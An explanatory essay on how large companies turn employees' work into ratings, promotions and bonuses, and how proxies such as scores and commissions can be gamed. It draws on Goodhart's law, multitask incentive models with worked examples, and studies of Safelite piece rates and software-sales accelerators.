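# Can employees serve the company and its customers while ignoring pay, status and promotion?

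## How do large companies turn work into pay and rank?

Employees of large companies regularly have to choose between work that helps customers and work that will impress the people who decide their pay. For example, an engineer at an online shop might have a free month before her next performance review, which determines her bonus and her chances of promotion. She could fix a fault in the checkout page that loses a few orders every hour and that customers have complained about for a year, or she could build a recommendation panel that a vice-president wants to show at the next company meeting but that may not sell anything. Suppose she is right that the repair has more value, meaning what an employee's work adds for the company over time, including through its customers. The panel may still do more for her performance measures, the numbers and ratings used to decide pay, rank and dismissal.

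The question hardly comes up at a small company, because the founder can see who fixed the checkout. Will Larson, an engineering executive who has worked at Uber and Stripe, writes in *Designations, levels and calibrations* that small companies decide whom to promote and dismiss in a fairly ad hoc way, and that these decisions become a formal system as the company grows. Such a system is hard to avoid because executives become responsible for so many people. If every manager has eight direct reports, a front-line manager is responsible for 8 people, her own manager for 64, and an executive two levels further up for 4,096. That executive cannot read their code or find out which repair kept customers from leaving, yet she has to divide one budget among them. She needs proxies for the work that are short enough to compare, such as a rating, a count or a brief list of accomplishments. The processes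 described below all produce such proxies.

### From a year's work to a rating

The process starts when executives set targets for the company. Each layer of management turns these into narrower targets, and the engineer receives a list of projects and a written description of what the company expects at her level. If the checkout fault is on nobody's list, repairing it is less likely to count toward pay or promotion.

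GitLab, a software company, publishes its internal handbook, which gives the dates of its review cycle. The 2026 cycle covered work from February 2025 to January 2026. According to GitLab's *Talent Assessment*, employees could write a self-assessment between 12 and 23 January, and managers entered ratings and promotion nominations by 30 January. Leaders compared the ratings through February, and new salaries and titles took effect on 1 May. An employee who made a repair at the start of the period therefore waited about fifteen months to be rewarded for it, and someone had to remember the repair at review time.

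A self-review lets an employee put her work on record, but not much of it fits. *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Amazon asks corporate staff for three to five accomplishments that show their best work. A new panel is easy to list. A fix that stops orders from failing is harder to write up, and a fault that an engineer catches before any customer notices it is harder still.

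Colleagues may comment next. They are often the only people who know how bad the checkout code was, so their comments ought to help the engineer who repairs it, but the quality varies a great deal. Larson, in *Performance & Compensation (for Eng Execs)*, recalls that some teams found honest comment too uncomfortable and wrote nothing useful, while others believed in it and wrote comments worth reading. At Meta, employees spent about 330,000 hours on peer feedback, and fewer than a quarter of managers found it particularly useful, according to an internal memo described in Storyboard18's *Meta overhauls performance reviews with 300% bonus push for top talent*. Microsoft is retiring the tool that employees had used since 2018 to request such comments, saying that feedback works better in everyday conversation, as Chowdhury (2026) reports in *'Retired': Microsoft phases out Perspectives peer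 feedback tool*. Conversation may well be better for giving advice, but the old tool also let an employee's manager read what colleagues wrote, and the manager doesn't hear colleagues thank the employee in the corridor.

Then the manager proposes a rating. GitLab tells its managers to base 60% of it on the responsibilities and skills of the particular job and 40% on competencies it expects of everyone. It also publishes the distribution it expects: about 25% of staff "exceeding", 60 to 65% "performing", 10% "developing", and the rest too new to rate. GitLab says these shares are an expectation, unlike in forced ranking, which Microsoft once used and which requires a fixed share of employees to receive each rating. GitLab's managers can make exceptions but have to justify them, even when the whole team did well.

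Managers explain their proposed ratings in calibration, a round of meetings in which they compare ratings and adjust them until a given rating means roughly the same thing across teams. Without calibration, an employee's pay would depend on whether she had a lenient boss. In an organisation of several hundred engineers, by Larson's account, groups of five to eight managers first review everybody in their area. The managers who report to the head of engineering then meet and look mainly at promotions and at the top and bottom performers. Finally, the head of engineering settles the results with the HR department and the other executives. Each round takes the managers involved three to five hours. GitLab's *Calibration* describes a similar progression from team to group to larger unit.

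Very little of an employee's original work reaches the meeting. GitLab asks managers to bring notes that might list two or three strengths and two or three areas for improvement for each person. At a minimum, it requires live discussion only of people rated highest or lowest on both performance and potential for growth, so an engineer in the middle may not be discussed at all. Larson has come to think that results depend significantly on how comfortable each manager is with the process: some filibuster on behalf of their team, and others are terrible at presenting its work. A writer for LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, adds that because of the expense, companies are tempted to hold only one or two rounds, which might be enough for a small company but not for a large one.

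### Promotion and money

A high rating does not guarantee promotion, which needs a separate case. The manager argues that the employee has moved up a level, and the other managers look for weaknesses in the argument. *Promotion pathologies* lists the objections that Larson has most often seen block a candidate, and several apply to the checkout repair. One is that the work was too easy. Somebody who cleans up a neglected area can produce large gains without doing anything that colleagues consider hard enough for the next level. Another is that nobody can tell how much of a shared result was hers. That worry pushes some teams towards individual projects, which Larson calls "a brittle, slow and sad way for a team to work". The recommendation panel faces a different objection, that the work was good but had no impact. Either project can also fail to earn a promotion because the company has a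 budget for only so many. Microsoft has lately told managers to reduce the number of engineers in higher-level positions, which will make such refusals more common.

Some companies have a separate committee decide senior promotions, and Google employees describe spending months on written promotion packets that did not get them promoted. Employees can sometimes avoid this process. GitLab's *Promotions and Transfers*, for example, also lets staff apply and interview for an open position.

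Rank matters because it caps salary. Companies buy data on what other employers pay at each level and express each salary as a ratio to that benchmark. In the pattern Larson describes as common, new hires start at about 0.95 of the benchmark, newly promoted staff start at about 0.9 of the benchmark for their new level, and pay rises stop at 1.1. If the benchmark is $200,000, an engineer who stays at her level cannot earn a salary above $220,000 until the benchmark rises, however many faults she fixes. The total of all pay awards must also fit the company's budget, and when it does not, the company nearly always cuts the awards.

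Bonuses depend more directly on the rating. Meta's system for 2026 has four ratings, each with a multiplier on the base bonus, and two review cycles a year. The last column of the table below applies the multipliers Angelo reported to a hypothetical base bonus of $20,000.

| Rating at Meta | Expected share of staff | Multiplier | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | about 20% | 200% | $40,000 |
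| Excellent | about 70% | 115% | $23,000 |
| Needs Improvement | about 7% | up to 50% | up to $10,000 |
| Not Meeting Expectations | about 3% | none | $0 |

Meta also gives a 300% award to a small group whose impact it considers truly exceptional. For most employees, then, the difference that matters is the $17,000 between the two upper rows.

Share awards rise and fall in value with the whole company, so no manager has to judge anyone's work, but each employee receives only a tiny fraction of the value they add. An engineer who owns one share in every hundred thousand, and whose repair adds a million dollars to the company's worth, gains ten dollars. A bonus tied to company results has the same weakness. LinkedIn has split its corporate bonus equally between company and individual performance, but from fiscal year 2027 only individual performance will count, with managers deciding the payouts,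 as Chowdhury (2026) reports in *LinkedIn changes employee bonuses for 2027*. A spokesperson said that the company wanted a more direct connection between performance and pay, but the change will achieve this only if managers assess performance well. Not every company is moving this way. In Tilo (2026), *Company performance overtakes individual performance in bonus decisions*, employers name company performance as the top influence on bonuses.

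### What the participants want

Larson attributes the system's faults to the different aims of the people in it, and he has never come across a process that satisfies them all. Employees want useful feedback, quick promotion and as much pay as they can get. Managers want to be fair to their team and to keep the promises they have already made about promotion and pay. The HR department wants every employee to receive at least passable feedback, and wants a written record that will support the company in a legal dispute or satisfy an auditor. Executives have to choose among candidates whom different managers have judged by different standards, spend a fixed sum to further the company's objectives, and limit the damage that inexperienced managers do. On Larson's list, everyone except the HR department also wants to finish quickly or to contain somebody else's mistakes.

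Customers do not take part in deciding pay and rank. Executives, who are the furthest from the checkout page, come closest to considering value because they want to spend the budget in the company's interest.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Three well-known maxims describe what can go wrong when people attach consequences to a proxy. None was originally about office workers' performance reviews.

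Goodhart's law began as a remark about central banks by the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by steering the quantity of money, and each country chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In an encyclopedia entry reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. The best-known version came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and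 Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to cases where people push a useful metric so far that pushing it further achieves nothing or does harm.

Employees can game promotion criteria, which means raising a performance measure through actions that add little or no value. Stripe's criteria included mentorship, presumably because good senior engineers tend to help junior ones. Larson met employees there who booked a meeting with a colleague who hadn't asked for one, then declared that they had mentored somebody.

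Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, proposed a more pessimistic law than Goodhart's in the 1970s. He argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will damage the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his cases was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. As Goodhart's law predicts, the scores no longer measured what the children knew, but the teaching also got worse, which is the harm Campbell added. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

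The management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* in 1975 and updated it as Kerr (1995). The article collects cases in which rewards encouraged the wrong behaviour from the start. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. An insurance company tried to promote accuracy in paying surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid customers generally kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The same company gave outstanding workers a 5% rise, nearly everyone else 4%, and the grossly negligent 3%, but workers could lose the entire rise after three absences in six months, and attendance was excellent.

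Kerr offers four causes: managers' fascination with objective criteria, their attention to whatever is most visible, hypocrisy, and a concern for fairness or morality over efficiency. Hypocrisy deserves more notice than it gets. Sometimes the rewarder wants A all along and only talks about B, and the vice-president at the online shop may just want something to show on stage. Boettger and Greer (1994) give a more charitable explanation in their reply to Kerr, *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do it. Economists have also built a formal model of a related difficulty, the multitasking problem, in which rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest.

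All three maxims rest on collected examples, so they establish that such failures happen and leave open how often, or how much they cost.

### What it would mean to ignore the rewards

If the question is whether the engineer can ignore her review and keep her job, published figures suggest that this is not too hard. Meta expects about nine in ten employees to land in its top two ratings, and calibration tends to leave an unremarkable employee's rating unchanged. But Meta also cut about 5% of its workforce in 2025, targeting low performers.

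An employee who ignores the review may still keep a middling rating, but to be promoted she needs her manager to make a case for her that convinces other managers.

The example has so far assumed that the engineer's judgement is a better guide than the proxy. If it isn't, the company may be worse off when she ignores the review. Goals give engineers information as well as incentives. If the executives already plan to replace the whole checkout in the spring, the repair wastes a month, and an engineer who pays no attention to what her superiors reward may be the last to find out. The company and its customers can also want different things. A subscription business may earn more, at least for a while, from a cancellation button that nobody can find, so an engineer who moves it to the top of the page protects customers but doesn't clearly help her employer.

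"Ignore" is also ambiguous, because it can describe what an employee wants or what she chooses to work on. An engineer who does not care about promotion may build the recommendation panel because she enjoys making new things, and receive an excellent rating for it. Another may badly want promotion but repair the checkout because she cannot bear to leave it broken. Kerr accepts that some employees will care about doing their job well without a formal reward, but says that in such cases the rewarder is "only a fortunate bystander". Managers in a calibration meeting rate the work they hear about and cannot reliably judge the motive behind it, so any penalty for ignoring rewards should fall mostly on the choice of work. Evidence about how people with little interest in money fare in their careers is therefore not enough, by itself, to predict what will happen to the engineer if she does not build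 the panel.

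## Why can a company not simply reward what it wants?

It is hard for the shop to pay the engineer directly for the value she adds, because nobody there knows exactly what either project is worth. Such pay would spare her the choice between them. If the checkout repair were worth more than the recommendation panel, the shop would offer a larger bonus for the repair, and she would do it for the money. But orders rise and fall with the season, the advertising budget and the work of several hundred colleagues, and some of the benefit of a repair comes years later, from customers who might otherwise have left. Her manager may have a fair idea of what she adds, but a court could not check it, so a written promise to pay her a share of that value would be close to unenforceable. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001), a survey of the economics of incentives, therefore assumes that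 no enforceable contract can depend on an employee's total contribution. Companies have to rely instead on numbers they can observe, or on a manager's judgement.

Some of those numbers are very broad. *Paying for Performance*, part of a textbook on the economics of personnel, compares a chief executive with a custodian at the same firm. The share price reflects anything either of them can do to change the firm's value. That makes it a reasonable basis for the chief executive's pay, but almost everything that moves it is beyond the custodian's control. If his pay depended on it, he would want extra money for accepting the risk. The firm could instead use a measure closer to his job, such as the pounds of trash he hauls away per shift. Luck would then matter much less, but he would have a reason to throw out things that people still need, especially heavy ones.

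Economists call this second problem distortion, meaning the degree to which the actions that raise a measure differ from those that raise value. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007) describes the same trade-off for chief executives. Judging a chief executive on accounting figures instead of the share price exposes him to less risk but often makes him too concerned with the short term. In the textbook, "pay" means any reward that a firm varies with performance, including a better office, more interesting assignments and promotion, so the reasoning applies to these as well as to money.

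### One kind of effort or several

Economists used to focus on the role of luck in an employee's output. In their classic model, she makes a single kind of effort, and her output is that effort plus random noise. A larger bonus makes her work harder, but it also makes her income less certain. The best bonus is therefore smaller when output is noisier or when she dislikes risk more. Because the model has only one kind of effort, she can work too little but cannot work on the wrong thing. Gibbons admits he is embarrassed that the classic model "cannot even express Kerr's title", which refers to the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B.

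The classic model also failed to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and employees who would respond to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by modelling a worker with several tasks, so that a bonus affects how she divides her attention as well as how hard she works. One of their examples was a dispute of the time about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents thought a fixed wage would be better because they expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

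Their simplest proof concerns a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing to her. The builder does not mind working up to a certain number of hours, and he finds care and hurrying equally tiring. If she pays him a fixed sum, he is willing to work those hours and has no reason to refuse to divide them between care and speed as she asks. If she adds a bonus for punctuality, he earns more by hurrying, so he stops taking care and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a builder who does not mind uncertain pay.

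The result is this extreme because the builder doesn't care how he spends his time, so a one-dollar bonus is enough to shift all of it. Real workers have habits and preferences, and a small bonus will usually shift only some of their effort. A bonus can even help the unmeasured task. If teaching basic skills makes it easier for a teacher to teach reasoning as well, then in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the company should offer a larger reward for test scores. So a company cannot choose a bonus for one part of a job without knowing what else the employee does with the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that rewarding individual projects is dangerous when people also work in teams and nobody can tell who contributed what, so piece rates may work especially badly in large hierarchies.

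Some business practice fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms by Anderson and Schmittlein, who found that the difficulty of measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent representatives. They also note that franchisees of fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. A franchisee who lets the restaurant decline loses part of her own investment, so it is less risky to reward her strongly for this month's sales. This pattern supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because it would also appear if more ambitious people chose to buy franchises.

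### The best bonus for a distorted score

Gibbons sets out a simpler version of the model, in which the best bonus is a number that anyone can calculate. Suppose an engineer can work on new features or on repairs, and call the amounts of effort a₁ and a₂. A unit of effort on features adds f₁ to value and a unit on repairs adds f₂. The company cannot observe value, but it can observe a score, which rises by g₁ for each unit of effort on features and by g₂ for each unit on repairs. So:

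value = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, or f·a for short

score = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, or g·a for short

Luck affects both, but the engineer in this version does not mind risk, so only averages matter. The burden of her effort is ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each further unit of work on a task is more tiring than the one before. Her pay is a fixed salary plus her score times a bonus rate b.

An engineer who cares only about pay compares what one more unit of effort earns her with what it costs her. Another unit of effort on features earns b × g₁ and, with this cost formula, costs a₁. She adds effort until the two are equal, so a₁ = bg₁. In the same way, a₂ = bg₂, or a = bg for short. The values f₁ and f₂ play no part in her choice. A higher bonus rate makes her do more of everything that counts towards the score, but it cannot change the proportions.

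The company wants the largest surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort. The cost matters to the company because it must pay her enough to make the job worth taking. The salary only divides the surplus between them. Putting a = bg into the surplus gives

surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

where f·g is f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g|² is g₁² + g₂². The surplus rises with b at first and then falls, because extra effort becomes more and more expensive. It is largest at

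b* = f·g / |g|²

We can draw f and g as arrows on a sheet of paper, with features along one axis and repairs along the other. If θ is the angle between the arrows, the formula for the rate becomes b* = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ. The ratio of lengths only adjusts for scale, since a company that awards twice as many points for the same work should pay half as much per point. The angle measures distortion. When the arrows point the same way, cos θ is 1, and effort that raises the score raises value in the right proportions. When they are at right angles, cos θ is 0, and the company should pay nothing for the score.

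The angle also determines how much surplus the company loses to distortion. If the company could choose effort directly, it would pick a = f and get a surplus of ½|f|². With the best possible bonus on the score, it gets ½|f|² cos²θ, which is a share cos²θ of the possible surplus. That share is half at an angle of 45 degrees and a quarter at 60 degrees.

George Baker, an economist at Harvard, developed the idea of a distorted measure in work published in 1992, and his *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up a persistent confusion about what makes a measure good. A score can be a poor basis for rewards even if it has moved together with value in the past. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, yet a manager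 whose pay depends on earnings can still neglect everything that would benefit the firm in later years. A company therefore needs to know what people will do to raise a score, not just whether it used to rise in good years.

### Two engineers and one bonus

These numbers are invented to illustrate the formulas. Suppose that at the online shop, a unit of effort adds $3,000 of value when spent on features and $4,000 when spent on repairs. The shop gives engineers 5 points per unit of effort on the features they launch and no points for repairs. So f = (3, 4), in thousands of dollars, and g = (5, 0). Then f·g is 15 and |g|² is 25, so the best bonus rate is 15/25 = 0.6, or $600 a point.

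Ana follows the bonus, so she chooses effort of 0.6 × 5 = 3 on features and none on repairs. Her colleague Ruth ignores the bonus and cares about the value she creates, though only half as much as she would care about her own money. She adds effort to each task until the cost to her of adding more equals half the value it would create, which gives 1.5 on features and 2 on repairs.

| | Effort on features | Effort on repairs | Score | Bonus | Value | Value minus cost of effort |
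|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Ruth | 1.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Ideal engineer | 3 | 4 | 15 | 9 | 25 | 12.5 |

Ruth creates more value than Ana, and her work is less of a strain because she spreads her effort over two tasks, but her score and bonus are half of Ana's. Ignoring the bonus costs her $4,500. A manager who saw only the scores would think Ana was twice as good.

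The shop gains even though Ana's bonus equals all the value she creates, because someone who expects a $9,000 bonus for work she would do for $4,500 will accept a salary that is $4,500 lower. That gain is 36% of the best possible surplus, which equals cos²θ, since cos θ here is 0.6.

The ideal engineer does as much work on features as Ana and also does 4 units of repairs, but she gets nothing for the repairs, so her score is the same as Ana's. So nobody can tell from the scores alone whether an engineer with a high score has neglected the rest of the job, or whether one with a low score, like Ruth, is idle.

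The shop might try to solve the problem by scoring repairs too. If the score rose only when an engineer made a useful repair, the shop could pay for that separately and get the ideal effort from Ana. In practice it would probably count closed repair tickets, and an engineer can split one repair into five tickets. The score would also have to affect the engineers in some way. Van de Poll (2026), in *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations*, points out that recording another indicator does not by itself change how the work gets done. Ana would have no reason to look at a chart of repairs that did not affect her pay.

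### Why employees who care need smaller bonuses

Ruth ignores the bonus completely, which is unusual. Suppose instead that she cares about value as before but also likes money. The bonus then adds to the effort she would make anyway, so she does 1.5 + 5b units of work on features and 2 on repairs. If the shop pays her the same rate as Ana, 0.6, she does 4.5 units on features. That is more than the ideal engineer does, and the last units add less value than their cost of effort. Value minus the cost of effort comes to about 9.4, the same as when she ignored the bonus, so the bonus produces no net gain.

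The best rate for her is 0.3. At that rate she does 3 units of features and 2 of repairs, which creates value of 17 and leaves a surplus of 10.5. In general, if an employee gives value a weight of k, where 0 means she doesn't care about it and 1 means she cares about it as much as her own money, the best rate is (1 − k) times the best rate for somebody who cares only about pay. At k = 1 it is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion for an employee who shares the employer's objective. She does the right thing without a bonus, so a bonus can only move her away from it.

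This calculation leaves out the satisfaction Ruth gets from being useful. If the surplus includes it, the best rate stays at 0.6, because extra features both please her and help the shop. Including it would make sense if the shop could lower her salary to reflect how much she enjoys the work. Large companies usually cannot adjust salaries so finely, since they set them by level and market benchmark. When the salary is stuck at some minimum, every dollar of bonus is an added cost to the company. The best rate then falls to 0.3 for Ana and 0.15 for Ruth, so the employee who cares about value should again get the weaker bonus.

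*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) analyses a minimum salary of this kind for schools, hospitals and charities. A worker carries out a project that either succeeds or fails, and more effort makes success more likely. She has no savings, so the employer cannot fine her for failure. Unless she has a very attractive job offer elsewhere, the best bonus for success is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and to her. If it is worth 0.6 to the employer and nothing to her, the bonus is 0.3 and the chance of success is 30%. If it is worth 0.2 to her, the bonus falls to 0.2 but the chance of success rises to 40%. A worker who cares about the result at least as much as the employer gets no bonus. A better outside offer raises the bonus, though a motivated worker still gets less than an unmotivated one with the same offer.

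Besley and Ghatak assume that people in profit-seeking firms work only for money. Ruth, the engineer who cannot bear to leave the checkout broken, suggests that this is too strict, but a company still should not count on finding many people like her. Unfortunately for Ruth, their model also implies that the company does best to pay her a smaller bonus, because she would do much of the work anyway.

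So far, working on features has not made repairs any more tiring for Ruth. Gibbons notes that his cost formula assumes this, and the assumption matters a good deal. Suppose instead that her tiredness depends on her total effort, as it does for Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, so that her cost is ½(a₁ + a₂)². With no bonus, she spends all her effort on repairs, which she cares about more, and the surplus is 6. Once the bonus rate rises above 0.1, she prefers to work on features and drops repairs altogether. The surplus is then at most 4.5. The shop does better to pay her no bonus for features, even though they are valuable and it measures them perfectly.

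### When a large bonus is worth paying

Under the same formulas, strong incentives are best when distortion is low and employees have little wish to do the work for its own sake. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a car windshield installation company that switched from salaries to piece rates. Output increased, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new system attracted and kept workers who did well under it. It is easy to check whether a windshield is in place, and installers have few other duties to neglect. Gibbons treats the case as an exception because few jobs are so narrow and so easy to monitor.

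Strongly motivated employees may still need a bonus, because they can be devoted to the wrong thing. *Paying for Performance* gives the example of researchers in corporate laboratories, who may love cutting-edge science more than products that anybody will buy. Doctors may care about quality of treatment without wanting to weigh its cost. In both cases an employer may need incentives to redirect effort. In the constructed example, an engineer might enjoy repairs enough to do 4 units unpaid but have no interest in features. The best bonus rate for features is then the full 0.6, and with it she does exactly what the ideal engineer does, provided that the two tasks do not compete for her energy. A smaller bonus makes sense when employees are willing to do the measured work unpaid, so a company would need to know what they care about as well as how much.

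### Risk, gaming and who takes the job

The formula can be extended to include risk. If an employee dislikes uncertainty, the company has to compensate her for it, and the best rate becomes f·g / (|g|² + rσ²), where r measures her dislike of risk and σ² measures how noisy the score is. A noisier score should therefore mean a smaller bonus. However, *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that research had found no convincing relationship of this kind, and that in a range of occupations performance pay was more common where uncertainty was greater. This is a reason to doubt the exact size of any bonus calculated with such a formula. It weakens the argument about distortion less, because that argument does not depend on anyone's dislike of risk.

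Employees also learn new ways to raise a score over several years, whereas the model treats g as fixed and known. Suppose that one useful activity and one useless trick raise a score equally, and that value depends only on the useful activity. The best bonus rate is then half what it would be without the trick, and the company achieves half the possible surplus. If employees discover a second trick that works equally well, both fractions fall to a third. A bonus that was sensible when the company introduced it may therefore be too large a few years later, even though the work itself has not changed.

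The model's bonus also rises steadily with each point, while real rewards often come in steps, like the four ratings at Meta. An employee who has already reached the next step has no further reason to raise her score, while one just short of it has a very strong reason. Gibbons gives the example of the food company H.J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings had risen from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them, at some cost to the firm.

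Holmstrom and Milgrom consider their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Promotion takes longer, and an employee may also work to impress future employers. This incentive, known as career concerns, exists even without a bonus. Rewards can also change what people want. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) shows how a bonus can make a task less appealing to an employee when the person offering it knows more about the task than she does, because she may reasonably suspect that work which needs a bonus is unpleasant. If so, paying Ruth for features could make her care less about them, and the weight k, which the calculations above held constant, would fall as the bonus rose.

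Finally, the staff are fixed in the model, although a company's pay affects who joins and who stays. A large bonus for features will please people like Ana, and Ruth may leave if she gets tired of earning half as much. But abolishing the bonus would not necessarily attract more people like Ruth. Ana would also happily take a fixed salary, and in the model she would then do no work. The shop would need to tell them apart when hiring, and employers may not put much weight on the difference. In an experiment in *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (2025), participants acting as managers stated how much they valued workers who differed in their scores on a maths task and in their generosity, measured by how many tokens each had sent. At 58 of the 60 combinations compared, one more correct answer increased a worker's value to the managers substantially more than one more token did. The experiment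 cannot show that managers undervalue generosity, because a token and a correct answer are not equivalent units, but it does suggest that they would notice Ana's ability before Ruth's motives.

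## What do employees do when a number decides the reward?

In 1994 Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, began paying its installers by the window instead of by the hour, and output rose by more than a third. Safelite is the windshield company that Gibbons treats as an exception, and it had unusually good ways to make careless work expensive for the installer who did it.

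Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied 19 months of company records on about 3,700 Safelite installers. The new plan paid them about $20 a window and guaranteed them roughly $11 an hour, close to their old wage. An installer could therefore ignore the piece rate without taking a pay cut, and many earned only the guarantee.

The average installer's output rose 20%, from 2.69 windows in an eight-hour day to 3.23. But demand for car glass depends on storms and on how much people drive, and after adjusting for differences between months and years, Lazear first estimated the gain at 36%. The published version, Lazear (2000), gives 44%. Most of the difference is probably because the earlier estimate reported a rise of 0.36 in the natural logarithm of output as 36%, when it is an increase of about 43%.

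A company that introduces a piece rate should expect a smaller gain from its present staff than Safelite's overall gain. Safelite introduced the plan gradually, so Lazear could compare the same person's output under both kinds of pay, and it rose by about 20%. Much of the rest of the gain came from changes in who worked there. Turnover went up overall, but fast installers became less likely to leave compared with slow ones. The change in staff also explains why hours of paid sick leave fell by almost 60%. Individual installers took about as much as before, but the people who took a lot had left, and Safelite had hired people who took less.

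The installers who stayed also earned 9.6% more, a rise about half as large as the increase in output, while the average labour cost of a window fell from $44 to $35. Many companies concluded that the steeper they made incentives, the better the people they would attract, but Kellogg Insight's *How Higher Pay Incentives Can Backfire* describes later research that disputes this.

The obvious way to game a piece rate is to rush, but at Safelite a badly fitted windshield usually broke soon afterwards, and the company knew who had fitted it. That installer had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he could take another paying job. Lazear describes a second system, in which Safelite gave the repair to a randomly chosen worker at the same shop, who did it unpaid. That worker knew whose mistake he was fixing, and colleagues pressed installers who caused too many repairs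 to improve or resign. Other economists cite Safelite as a case in which quality did not fall under piece rates.

Lazear called Safelite a single data point, and one where the case for piece rates was especially strong. He doubted that piece rates would work as well in managerial and professional jobs.

### Commissions that accelerate

Software salespeople's work is also easy to count, because every deal has a price and a date. But they have much more control than an installer over when a sale takes place, and at many software companies their pay depends heavily on the date.

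Enterprise software is large, expensive software that companies buy after a year or two of negotiation. Its vendors commonly pay a commission rate that rises with the salesperson's total sales for the quarter, an arrangement called an accelerator. In a representative schedule from Larkin's *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, a salesperson earns $5,000 (2%) on a $250,000 deal if it is her only one that quarter, but $60,000 (24%) if her other sales that quarter exceed $6 million.

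Salespeople at the vendor he studied could take 20% off a price without asking anyone. Suppose a salesperson is having a big quarter, and a customer is content to buy next quarter, when she expects to sell little else. She offers the customer 20% off to sign now. The price drops from $250,000 to $200,000, and she earns $48,000 instead of the $5,000 she would have earned by waiting. The company receives $50,000 less from the customer and pays the salesperson $43,000 more, for a sale it would have made anyway.

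Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading vendor gave extra discounts to close deals in the quarter that earned them more, which cost the vendor 6 to 8% of its revenue. *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes his method. Larkin had records of nearly 8,000 deals, averaging around $350,000, that 412 salespeople closed over seven years. For each deal, he calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated how much extra discount the salesperson gave to close it in the quarter they preferred.

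Larkin found lower prices in quarters when the particular salesperson stood to gain. A reader who had spent 25 years in the industry, commenting on Kwak's article, blamed such discounts mainly on executives who press for sales before the quarter ends. He added that most salespeople are below their quota in any given quarter and so have no higher rate to chase. He may well be right about many companies, but pressure from executives should lower everyone's prices at the end of a quarter, not just those of salespeople who stand to gain. Customers benefited from the gaming because they paid less for the same software.

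The 6 to 8% is also a gross cost, and the vendor may have gained something in return. Kwak, who used to work in enterprise software, suggests that accelerators may make people work harder. He also suspects that experienced salespeople would take any new plan for a disguised pay cut, and that some would leave. Kuhn and Yu's *Kinks as Goals* provides some evidence that accelerators increase effort. It studied small retail sales teams whose commission rate jumped at certain sales levels, and found that average sales were higher on days when a team could reach a bonus or a jump. Shoppers mostly decide when to visit, so a retail team probably has less opportunity than a software salesperson to move a sale to a better-paid period.

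A company cannot rely on sales managers to stop the gaming, because managers have quotas too. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used records from 244 firms to study managers who were close to meeting their own quotas. Such a manager has a reason to keep a poor performer, whose few sales still help meet the manager's quota, and to lower that person's quota. Benson estimated that this motive explained 13 to 15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

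Making employees care more about the reward can make matters worse. Behavioural economists had proposed that employees would work harder if they received a bonus in advance and had to return it after missing the target. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes a trial at 294 car dealerships, which were randomly assigned to receive the same bonus before or after the sales period. Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5%, or $45 million over four months. Pierce suggests that the fear of losing the money strengthened the incentive to game the target.

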